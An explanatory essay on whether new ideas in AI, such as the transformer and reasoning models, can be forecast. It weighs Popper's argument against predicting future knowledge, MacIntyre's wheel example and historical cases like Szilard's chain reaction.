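# Can new ideas in AI be predicted? Popper's argument, reasoning models and the base rate of breakthroughs

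## What would it mean to predict a new idea in AI?

Forecasting artificial intelligence means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at some later date. Much of this work consists of measuring how fast computing power, data and test scores have grown, and extending those trends. But AI has also advanced through new ways to build or train a model, and a trend from before such an invention can be a poor guide to what comes after it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of what researchers now call reasoning models. On a hard mathematics exam for high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12%. Whether anyone could have predicted that depends on what exactly the prediction is about.

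### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts these strengths, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written for governments, divides this training into two stages.

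The first stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text, usually from the internet, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. A leading developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Grammar, facts and patterns of argument all help predict how a text continues, so the network learns a good deal of each.

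This first stage of training produces a model that continues text rather than one that does what a user asks. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) narrowed this gap with a second stage, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and to rank the model's own answers. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to train the language model to give answers that the reward model rated highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For this purpose, at least, the change of method mattered more than making the model over 100 times larger.

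Reasoning models come from reinforcement learning with another source of reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so no human judge is necessary. OpenAI gave few details of how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method at length in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a pretrained model and had it attempt each question 16 times. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping to a required format. No one graded the reasoning in between, and the researchers deliberately supplied no human examples of good reasoning. The algorithm then scored every attempt against the others on the same question:

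advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and count only the reward for correctness, 1 or 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, but limits how far the model can change in one step. If all 16 attempts fail, they all have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can only reinforce successes that already happen occasionally, which is one reason it needs a good pretrained model.

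Over 10,400 steps of this training, accuracy on the 2024 edition of the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to write "wait" and go back over its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers had not asked it to do either, but they had allowed for longer answers. When they doubled the maximum answer length late in training, both accuracy and length jumped.

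A language model does a roughly similar amount of computation for each token it writes, and it reads back what it has written before writing more. A longer chain of thought, as researchers call the written-out reasoning, therefore means more computation on the problem, and each step can build on the last. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. Its graphs put computing power on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in accuracy required multiplying the computing power each time. Still, developers could now improve results by using more computation on each answer, whereas for most of the previous decade, as Bengio and colleagues note, progress had come largely from bigger training runs.

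AI developers quickly shifted spending to the new reinforcement learning. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in a passage quoted in software developer Simon Willison's review of 2025 that this training yielded so much capability per dollar that it absorbed computing power intended for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size that year, while the reinforcement learning runs got much longer.

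### Which inventions count as paradigm shifts

A training paradigm is a general recipe for making models more capable, such as pretraining on text or reinforcement learning on checkable problems. For a forecaster, the most useful definition of a paradigm shift is the arrival of a training paradigm or network design that changes what more computing power can achieve. People who list such shifts in recent AI tend to name the same four. The table compares the dates in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, two essays that draw very different lessons from almost the same history.

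| Invention | What it opened up, according to Freethink | Date in Freethink | Date in Astral Codex Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (networks with many layers) | Large collections of labelled images | 2012 | 2010 |
| The transformer (the network design behind today's language models) | The text of the internet | 2017 | 2017 |
| Training on human feedback | People's judgements of good text | 2022 | 2022 |
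| Reasoning models | Automatic checkers, such as calculators and compilers | 2024 | 2024 |

The agreement is less solid than it looks. Freethink dates deep learning to 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, while Astral Codex Ten gives 2010 for "modern deep learning". Training on human feedback is harder to date. Freethink credits OpenAI's 2022 work with proposing it, but Ouyang and colleagues, who did that work, trace the method to 2017, when researchers used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, lists what developers concentrated on each year and so puts reinforcement learning on checkable problems under 2025, a year after o1. An invention's first description, first large success and general adoption can all have different dates, so anyone who counts inventions per decade has to use the same kind of date throughout.

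Freethink also doubts that the ideas were new. It says that the underlying mechanisms existed by the 1990s or earlier, and that each breakthrough came from applying them to a source of data that nobody had used at scale. That may understate the engineering, but it is a useful reminder that the word "idea" can mislead. In each case, a working combination of method, data and computing power changed the field, and parts of it had often existed for years.

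New ideas in AI also differ in size, which complicates the question. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort advances into three grades. "Business as usual" is incremental research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is about as large as the advance that produced the first reasoning models. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the whole field, as pretrained transformers did. Khoja had just co-written a definition of artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult), and he and Hiscott used the grades to judge how far off it was. To them, reducing invented facts and improving spatial reasoning looked like business as usual, while continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, looked like a standard breakthrough.

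Khoja and Hiscott base the grades on examples and offer no measurement that would distinguish a large standard breakthrough from a small paradigm shift. Both essays in the table list reasoning models alongside the transformer. Under the broader definition, any invention that changes what can be done with computing power is a paradigm shift, so reasoning models count too. The stricter usage will give a shorter list of paradigm shifts, with longer gaps between them.

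### Content, kind, date and rate

"Predicting a new idea" can mean at least four things, and the transformer shows how much they differ. In 2016 the best translation programs were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one position at a time. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the work on a single sentence cannot be spread across many processors. Many recurrent networks also had a component called attention, which lets a network draw directly on relevant words, however far away they are. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which uses attention without recurrence.

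Predicting the content of this idea in 2016 would have meant saying that the network should be built from attention alone, with a signal added to each word to mark its position because the network no longer reads in order. Someone who could say this in enough detail to be useful would have invented the transformer a year early. The philosopher Karl Popper's argument about future knowledge applies most directly to this kind of prediction.

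A forecast of kind is much easier to make. Before the transformer, a forecaster could have predicted that someone would find a design for language that needed less step-by-step computation. There were good grounds for this, because people were already trying. Vaswani and colleagues name three rival designs with the same goal, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, all of which processed positions in parallel. In ByteNet and ConvS2S, the number of operations needed to connect two words still grew with the distance between them, whereas in the transformer it stayed constant. A forecaster could have described the problem, and even what a solution would have to achieve, without having the solution. Khoja and Hiscott make a similar forecast for continual learning when they suggest that it may need only an advance on the scale of o1. The distinction between kind and content is a matter of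 degree, because a description of the problem can become so exact that little is left to invent.

A forecast can also predict the date. Vaswani and colleagues published in June 2017, so a forecast of "by the end of 2017" would have been correct. But knowing that several teams wanted a parallel design is not enough to predict whether success is six months or six years away.

A rate forecast predicts how many inventions of a certain size will arrive in a given period, say two in a decade. The transformer would count as one of them, but the forecast wouldn't describe it. Such forecasts are common in writing about AI. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a scenario of slow progress in which breakthroughs on the scale of transformers and reasoning models arrive only once "every few years". Someone could be right about this rate without knowing what the next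 breakthrough will be.

### The effect on capabilities, and why thresholds depend on it

None of the four covers what an idea will do once someone has it. The transformer's first measured effect would have looked modest to an outsider. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it scored 28.4 on a 100-point scale called BLEU, about two points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight chips. Vaswani and colleagues also showed that it could parse English sentences. Today most leading general-purpose models are transformers. Five years passed between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that time to scaling up. So someone who read the paper in 2017 knew the whole idea but would still have found its effects hard to predict.

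Large effects can also occur without a new paradigm. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in November 2025, as incremental improvements that nonetheless crossed "an invisible line", with programs that write code on a user's behalf going from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily work. This is one programmer's judgement of usefulness, and it need not mean that any measured trend changed. But it shows that a count of inventions is an imperfect guide to when abilities will change.

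Safety policy is mostly concerned with effects. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance in hacking or biology, at which a developer or regulator judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers usually commit to having specific protections in place if a model reaches a given level. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as models improve, in 2025. Several released models with additional safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They based that decision on what the models might enable, regardless of the training method.

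A new paradigm makes those decisions harder in two ways. First, it can improve many abilities at once. When OpenAI tested o1 under its own safety framework, it found that reasoning improved capabilities across its evaluations. Second, it can make the tests less reliable. *OpenAI o1* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a collection of reactions from the day of release, quotes the independent evaluator METR as saying that it "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" in the time it had. A threshold decision needs an upper bound because the developer has to show that the model falls below the threshold. This is harder to show for reasoning models, since the same model can do more when it uses more computing power on each answer. A developer who tests with little computing power may therefore underestimate what the model can do for a user with more.

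To prepare safeguards in time, then, a planner would like to know both when the next paradigm shift will come and how much it will add. There are two opposed views on whether the timing can be predicted. One is that nobody can date a paradigm shift in advance, even in principle. The best-known source of this view is Popper's claim that to predict future knowledge would be to have it already. The other is that paradigm shifts come regularly enough for a forecaster to give a probability that another will arrive by a certain year, without knowing what it will contain. Astral Codex Ten takes this second view and uses the time since past breakthroughs to estimate the wait for the next.

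## Did Popper prove that future knowledge cannot be predicted?

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher of science, best known for holding that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by evidence. His argument about future knowledge was part of his long campaign against historicism, his term for the belief that social science should predict history by finding its laws or trends. Marxism was his main example. Popper had been a communist for a while in his youth, and he dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to the victims of belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a short commentary on the book's preface, recounts that Popper had the main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a fruitless method. In the preface, he claimed to have refuted it on purely logical grounds.

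### The five steps

The preface condenses the refutation into five statements, which the essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes in full. In paraphrase:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
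4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicists are pursuing an impossible aim, and historicism collapses.

Only steps 1 and 2 are premises, as McDonough (2021) points out in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*. Each later step is inferred from earlier ones. Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Antibiotics, for example, changed history, and nobody could have taken them into account a century earlier. The argument therefore depends on step 2, which Popper himself called decisive.

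McDonough illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources. His prediction failed because people later learned more about farming and birth control. Malthus had left future discoveries out of his forecast, which amounted to predicting that none would matter. Anyone who extends a trend in AI test scores could be wrong in the same way if a new training paradigm arrives.

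Popper immediately added that he had refuted only predictions of developments that the growth of knowledge might influence. He accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. McDonough's example of a permissible prediction is that a precisely specified tax cut, in a precisely specified economy, will lead to growth of 2–3% over the next 12 months. A prediction of how much higher a model will score if it is trained by today's methods with ten times the computing power is of the same type. Popper's argument does apply to a prediction of how much higher the best model of 2030 will score, because the methods may have changed by then.

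Given that limit, step 3 is too broad. If knowledge only influences history, even strongly, some large developments may turn out the same whatever people learn. The philosopher David Gordon makes this point in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. Gordon does not believe that capitalism is doomed, but notes that someone could know that it was without knowing everything else about the future. Popper's argument therefore applies to a forecast only to the extent that the forecast depends on new knowledge. Forecasts of AI capabilities often depend on it a great deal, as the difference between GPT-4o and o1 on the same mathematics exam suggests.

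### Is step 2 true by definition?

Popper's short defence of step 2 is that, if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof.

It is possible to fill in the reasoning. Suppose a forecaster knows today that researchers will know some statement *p* next year. Nobody can know a falsehood, so *p* must be true. The forecaster can draw that conclusion too, and so already knows *p*. It follows that *p* will not be new next year. (The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later made the same point with a Stone Age forecaster who cannot predict the wheel without describing one.)

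This works only when the forecast specifies *p*. The forecast "Next year researchers will know that attention alone is enough for translation" gives away the discovery. But "Next year researchers will know something about translation that nobody knows today" contains no statement about translation that the forecaster could start using. Popper's sentence therefore applies only to knowing that a particular discovery will happen, not to knowing that there will be some discovery.

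Gordon thinks that even this gives Popper too much credit. By "future knowledge" Popper means knowledge that people will have later but don't have now, so by definition nobody has it now. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. Likewise, Popper has not shown that people in the future will know anything that we don't. Gordon would happily bet that they will, but on historical rather than logical grounds.

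Popper can answer part of this. His sentence begins with "if", so he assumes that knowledge grows rather than trying to prove it. The definition is also useful to a forecaster, because it implies that a sufficiently exact description of a new training method is the method. But Gordon is right that the definition doesn't show how much future progress will depend on knowledge that is new in this sense. If all AI progress over the next ten years came from methods that researchers have already published, Popper's sentence would still be true but would make no difference to any forecast.

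Another problem is that Popper, as Gordon notes, uses "knowledge" to mean roughly what people accept as part of science, not what is certainly true. The reasoning about *p* then fails at the step "nobody can know a falsehood", because a forecaster might correctly predict that scientists will accept a theory and still think it wrong, in which case the forecaster would have the theory but not as knowledge.

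Conversely, someone can have an idea without knowing whether it works, and this case matters more for AI. In 2016, someone could have sketched a network built from attention alone, as a guess. They would have had the idea of the transformer, but they would have needed training runs to learn that it translated better than the recurrent networks of the day. Predicting an idea in detail means having it, but doesn't provide evidence that it works. Freethink claims that the mechanisms behind recent breakthroughs were decades old. If so, much of what people lacked before each breakthrough was evidence about which old mechanism would work at scale, and on what data.

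Other philosophers have disagreed about the argument as a whole. Peter Urbach rejected it in his 1978 paper *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* and returned to the subject in 1985. In 2004 Eerik Lagerspetz defended it against some of its critics, but concluded that it rests on a weak form of historicism itself. Historicism could enter at step 1, which is a general claim about what drives history. Popper needs that claim to hold in the future as well as the past, so knowledge has to keep growing and keep affecting history. That is itself a prediction about the growth of knowledge, roughly that the number of important discoveries will stay well above zero. It is a very modest prediction, because it leaves open what the discoveries will be and when they will come. But Popper cannot use it as a premise and also conclude that all predictions about the growth of knowledge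 are impossible.

### The proof about self-prediction

Popper knew that his one-sentence defence was not a proof, and in the preface he refers to a stricter one, meant to show that no person or computer can scientifically predict its own future results. He had published an early version in a 1950 physics paper. Takács writes in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper derived that version from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Popper published the full argument in *The Open Universe* in 1982, though the biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, dates most of the text to 1962 or earlier.

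In that book, Popper argued against a doctrine he called "scientific" determinism. On this view, a calculator given the laws of physics and the present state of the world could predict any future event to any desired precision. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined such an intelligence around 1800. Popper asked what would happen if the calculator were part of the world and had to predict itself.

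Suppose someone asks a machine at one o'clock to describe its exact state at two o'clock, including everything it will have calculated by then.

- The machine first needs a description of its present state. Producing one takes time, say five minutes.
- It must then work out what it will do between one and two. But what it will do in that hour is work on this prediction, so it has to trace its own steps, starting with the five minutes it spent describing itself.
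- Tracing a step takes at least as long as performing it. The machine therefore starts five minutes behind itself and never catches up. At two o'clock it has got no further than 1:55.

A machine that tries to predict its own state at two o'clock by tracing its own steps will not finish until after two o'clock, when the result is no longer a prediction. A faster machine has the same problem, because it also has more steps to trace.

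The weak point is the assumption that tracing a step takes as long as performing it. A machine that repeats the same loop all day can predict its later state without tracing every step, because its position in the loop can be calculated directly. A machine programmed to print "7" at two o'clock can predict that at one. Popper's reasoning is stronger when the machine has to calculate something new, because any shortcut to tomorrow's result would be a faster way of getting that result. The machine would then have the result today instead of predicting it.

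Popper credited the technique to Alan Turing, citing a personal communication from about 1950. In 1936 Turing had used self-reference to prove that no program, call it H, can examine any program and its input and always report correctly whether that program will ever stop. If H existed, a programmer could use it to build another program, D. Given the text of any program, D runs H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. If H reports that the program stops, D runs for ever. If H reports that it runs for ever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports about it, so H is wrong about D. The same construction works against any candidate for H.

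In Popper's clock argument, the machine may get the right answer, but too late. Turing's theorem is different because H will get at least one case wrong no matter how long it runs.

### From one predictor to a society

Showing that a single machine cannot predict its own results does little to refute historicism, so Popper extended the proof to societies of predictors. He reasoned that the proof holds however complicated the predictor is, so a community of scientists who read one another's work counts as one large predictor. If one member forecasts what the others will find and tells them, the forecast becomes one of the community's results and may change what they do next. If that member keeps quiet, they have to assume that the secrecy will last, which depends on what they learn in the meantime. Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

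This extension shows only that a society cannot have a complete and exact forecast of its own results. One member can still correctly predict what another will find. For example, a teacher who has solved a problem can predict what a student will find next week, even though the result will be new to the student. But in that case the society already has the answer. To foresee a result that is new to everyone in the society, a predictor would have to be outside it.

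Step 2 of the preface, read naturally, also says that no growth of scientific knowledge can be predicted, while the self-prediction proof shows only that not all of it can be. Takács describes a recent version of the argument by the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who derives directly from Turing's theorem that no program can compute its own behaviour in every case. That is compatible with a program computing its behaviour in most cases. To show that a particular discovery is unpredictable, Popper has to rely on his one-sentence defence that nobody can spell out the discovery in advance without already having it.

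### Would an outside predictor do better?

Philosophers have used a simple machine to argue about outside predictors. In Takács's version, a superintelligent computer called SIP9000 has to predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. The universe is deterministic, and SIP9000 can use every law of nature and unlimited computing power. But it has to record its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button, and a circuit called the Negator then lights the bulb of the other color. The recorded prediction is therefore always wrong, even if SIP9000 has an exact description of the circuit.

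Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, whose 2010 paper Takács discusses, argue that the paradox arises only if three conditions are all met. The predictor must be part of the same universe as the thing it predicts, the prediction must reach that thing, and the thing must be set up to defy it. Someone who predicts a neighbour's vote and posts the prediction in a sealed letter, which the neighbour opens after the election, can be right. On this view, an outside predictor avoids the paradox.

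Gijsbers disagrees. An outside predictor must use some procedure to reach its answer. If the universe contains something that can run the same procedure, it can work out the prediction and do the opposite, even if nobody tells it the prediction. Takács sides with Gijsbers, and adds that when a predictor affects the thing it predicts, the two form a single system and the problem becomes one of self-prediction again. But Takács accepts that a predictor may be right about a completely independent agent. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the paradox shows only the obvious fact that nobody can make a prediction and at the same time act to disprove it.

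Syrakos's view seems the most accurate for forecasting discoveries. Gijsbers may well be right that no procedure can predict every possible system, since someone could build a system to defeat it. But research laboratories do not choose their results to defeat forecasts, although they do react to them. McDonough gives the example of Marx, who warned capitalists in his books about the revolution he predicted and so gave them a chance to prevent it. Popper called this sort of influence the Oedipus effect. In AI, a forecast could just as easily help bring about what it predicts, because a published forecast that some kind of method will succeed gives companies a reason to try it. Even Takács's own example, in which a friend announces that you will order paella, can end with you ordering it, unless you are determined to prove the friend wrong.

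Turing's and Popper's reasoning doesn't rule out prediction by a faster machine, which could run a slower machine's program and produce its output first. But if a machine simulated the world's AI researchers fast enough to reach their next breakthrough before they did, it would have made the breakthrough itself. If people could read its output, human society would have the idea from that day on, so the forecast would be an early discovery. This applies both to AI systems that do research and to Laplace's imaginary intelligence.

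In practice, no one is close to predicting research in this way. The predictor would need to know nearly everything relevant that the researchers know, as well as the outcomes of experiments they have not run. It would also need extremely accurate data, because a tiny difference in the starting conditions can lead to an enormous difference later. Popper uses a result by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard to show this in *The Open Universe*, and Maynard Smith stresses this part of the book. These obstacles are serious, but they are practical and physical, whereas Popper had promised a refutation "for strictly logical reasons".

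### Probabilities

Popper's proof is about exact prediction. He attacked the determinist claim that the future can be predicted to any desired degree of precision. Maynard Smith, who found this part of the book reasonable, summarized one of its conclusions as "no calculator can predict its own future with certainty". A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of a new training paradigm by 2028 claims neither that precision nor certainty.

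A computer can predict how often a result will occur even when it cannot predict the individual results. Suppose it is about to calculate the next thousand digits of pi, which no one has calculated before. These digits are its own future results, and it can only find out what they are by doing the calculation. Yet it can reliably predict that about a hundred of them will be sevens, because each numeral makes up about a tenth of the digits calculated so far. If the earlier digits had shown no regularity, the computer would have had no basis for a forecast, and the missing regularity would have been enough to explain why, without any argument about self-prediction.

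An opponent could also undermine probabilistic forecasts. A modified Negator could read the probability that SIP9000 gives to each bulb and always light the less likely one. SIP9000's forecasts would then look poor, however carefully it hedged. But this again requires a device that reads the forecast and acts against it.

Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a related objection, which *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* reports. Daniel allowed that Popper's proof might be correct for some technical sense of "predict", but not for the everyday sense that matters for decisions. Governments have good reason to plan for climate change even though the economy and technology of 2100 are unpredictable in Popper's sense. The essay replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends,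 which can stop. That may be a good reason to distrust a particular AI forecast, but it concerns the quality of the evidence, not Popper's logical argument. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, also discussed where the Popperian critique "overshoots its goal".

Probabilistic forecasts also give social science a way to test its predictions. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, shares the logical positivists' view that additions to scientific knowledge have to pass tests of predictive success. By that standard, Popper's argument threatens any social science whose subject keeps changing with new inventions, not just Marxism, because such a science will have trouble passing those tests over long periods. Its forecasts of probabilities or rates can at least be tested. If a forecaster expects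 about two major AI breakthroughs per decade and eight arrive, that is evidence against the forecast, even though it named none of them.

### What the proof covers

Popper's arguments establish that no predictor can be sure of working out all its own future results before it reaches them, and nor can a society of predictors that share their findings. They also establish that nobody can spell out a discovery and show that it is correct before it has been made, because doing both would amount to making the discovery.

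Together, these rule out reliable forecasts of the **content** of future knowledge. Someone may still guess a new training method correctly, but the method then already exists as a conjecture, and only the evidence that it works is still to come.

Popper's argument doesn't rule out forecasts of the **kind** of discovery to come, as long as the description leaves something to discover. Gordon mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build a set. They described what it would do but not how it would work.

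**Dates** are harder to classify, because someone can know when an answer will arrive without knowing the answer. A thief who tries all 1,000 settings of a three-digit lock, at four seconds each, will open it within 67 minutes, but can't say in advance which number will work. The thief has a complete list of candidates, though, and AI researchers have no such list of possible training methods. Turing's theorem implies that no general method can guarantee a date for every open-ended search. If a method could give a reliable deadline for every program that eventually stops, one could run any program until its deadline and see whether it had stopped, which would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. This doesn't rule out dating a particular search, or spreading probabilities over the years in which it might succeed.

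Popper's proof does not rule out forecasts of the rate of new ideas. Someone can expect two paradigm shifts in the next ten years without knowing any part of either idea, just as the computer can expect a hundred sevens. Whether breakthroughs in AI have anything like the regularity of the digits of pi is an empirical question.

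## Can we expect an idea without already having it?

Popper's arguments leave room for forecasts that name only the kind of discovery to come. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) pointed out that a forecaster may also lack the concept needed to say what is coming. Like Popper, he was a former Marxist. He eventually rejected both Marxism and "modern liberal individualism" in favour of an ethics drawn from Aristotle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*.

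In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre attacked the authority of managers and officials who claim a scientific understanding of society. That claim depends on social scientists being able to predict, and he thought their record was dismal. In one of his examples, sophisticated growth forecasts for the OECD's mostly rich member countries did worse than assuming the average growth rate of the previous ten years. He thought better theories would help only so far, because human affairs have four permanent sources of unpredictability, one of which is invention.

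### The Stone Age forecaster

Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then stops in dismay. Nobody is going to invent the wheel now, because the forecaster has just invented it by explaining what it is.

MacIntyre credited the example to Popper and argued more generally that to predict an invention, you have to say what it is. If the invention consists of a radically new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it. He called this "radical conceptual innovation" and thought the idea of predicting it was incoherent.

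The argument applies only to "radical" innovation, which excludes new combinations of old concepts. This restriction answers the objection that Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone could build them, and that the myth of Icarus is far older. MacIntyre replied that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together, so predicting a flying machine required no radical innovation.

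This argument is about concepts, so unlimited time and computing power would not help MacIntyre's forecaster predict an invention without the concept of it. Popper's self-prediction proof is about computation, and his machine fails because it runs out of time. MacIntyre's argument even excludes guesses, since a person without the concept of a wheel can't guess that someone will invent one. But it is narrower in another way, because Popper's proof covers any result that the predictor has yet to calculate, including digits of pi, which involve no new concept. Another of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability is closer to Popper's proof: people cannot predict some of their own future actions. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists it alongside the wheel argument.

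By MacIntyre's test, recent inventions in AI look more like flying machines than wheels. The transformer and the reasoning model both combined existing parts. His argument doesn't show that predicting either was incoherent, although predicting them may have been very hard.

The wheel also may not pass the test. In the story, the friend understands the explanation, so the forecaster must have built the new concept from ones they already shared, such as roundness and turning. If that counts as combining old concepts, the wheel is no more radical than the flying machine. MacIntyre gives no rule for telling radical concepts from combinations of old ones, and the difference is probably one of degree.

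### Saying what it will do

The weaker premise is that a forecaster must say what the invention is. The Stone Age forecaster could have said, "Within ten years someone will find a way for one person to move a load that now takes four." The wheel would make this forecast true, even though the forecast contains no hint of a wheel. It is less specific than a forecast of the wheel, since a better sledge or a tame ox would also make it true, but that matters little to a forecaster who cares about what people will be able to do rather than how.

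The nuclear chain reaction shows how detailed such a description can be. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent the next year. He knew what the element had to do and what would follow if it existed, but not which element it was or whether there was one.

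He spent years looking. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that maintaining it no longer seemed necessary. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium struck by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Physicists soon understood that the nucleus had split, and early in 1939 experiments showed that the splitting released extra neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942.

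Nuclear fission was a radically new concept in physics, yet it filled a gap that Szilard had described five years earlier without having the concept. This is hard to reconcile with MacIntyre's claim unless "predicting an invention" means predicting its inner workings. But such a description has limits. Szilard understood the gap as well as anyone, and he gave up in the same month that fission was discovered.

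An early description of television included much of the method. In 1908 the engineer Alan Campbell-Swinton proposed in a letter to *Nature* that a beam of cathode rays could scan the picture at the sending end while another beam, moving in step, redrew it at the receiving end. Electronic television later worked in much this way, but he had no suitable transmitter. John Logie Baird gave the first public demonstration of television in 1926, using spinning discs instead. A prediction of only "moving pictures sent over a distance" therefore came true before a prediction that specified Campbell-Swinton's method.

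Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, while Szilard had no such proof that a chain reaction was possible. Even so, people working on powered flight could not predict when they would succeed. Wilbur Wright later confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

We remember these stories because the pessimists were wrong, but optimists can be wrong just as easily. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. This was a well-formed forecast of kind. Bhabha named a gap, had the sun as evidence that fusion releases energy, and left the method open. Twenty years later there was no such method. Some gaps can never be filled, however well we describe them. A perpetual motion machine, for example, is easy to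 describe but impossible to build. Describing a problem therefore only makes a forecast possible, and we need further evidence to expect a solution or to say when it will come.

### When the concept is missing

A forecaster who describes inventions by what they do can still miss the ones whose uses nobody has reason to expect. Wilhelm Röntgen was studying electrical discharges in 1895 when a screen near his apparatus began to glow. The cause was X-rays, and within weeks doctors were using them to photograph bones. A doctor in 1890 might well have wished to see a fracture without cutting the patient open, but had no reason to think this would soon be possible.

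In other cases people see the gap but misjudge its importance. The designers who wanted to process sentences in parallel in 2016, for example, were mostly trying to improve translation.

*Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse, 2024) recounts a different mistake, made by the philosopher C. D. Broad in 1925. Chemists knew a great deal about the separate elements but had to discover the properties of each new compound by experiment. Broad concluded that nobody could deduce those properties, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the elements. In 1926 and 1927 physicists applied quantum mechanics to chemical bonds, which made it possible to deduce them systematically. Broad had mistaken a missing concept for a permanent limit. Lohse notes that his view had been persuasive because chemists already knew so much and still had no general theory. Knowing the problem in detail had not helped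 them see that the solution was a year or two away.

Lohse uses the case to distinguish temporal from epistemic unpredictability. Temporal unpredictability is a failure to foresee an event, such as OpenAI's release of a reasoning model in September 2024. Epistemic unpredictability is a failure to derive new knowledge from what one already knows, whether or not the new knowledge is about the future. Broad's claim about compounds was epistemic, since it would be equally true or false of a compound made the day before but not yet examined.

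Being unable to foresee an event is different from being unable to produce the knowledge involved, and either can occur without the other. MacIntyre's wheel example combines them, because the forecaster supposedly can't foresee the event when nobody can yet produce the knowledge. A chemist today can calculate properties of a molecule without knowing whether anyone will ever make it. The sponsor of a drug trial can know that the results are due in June without knowing whether the drug works. In AI, people often can't derive what a method will do even after it has been invented, as was true of the first readers of the transformer paper.

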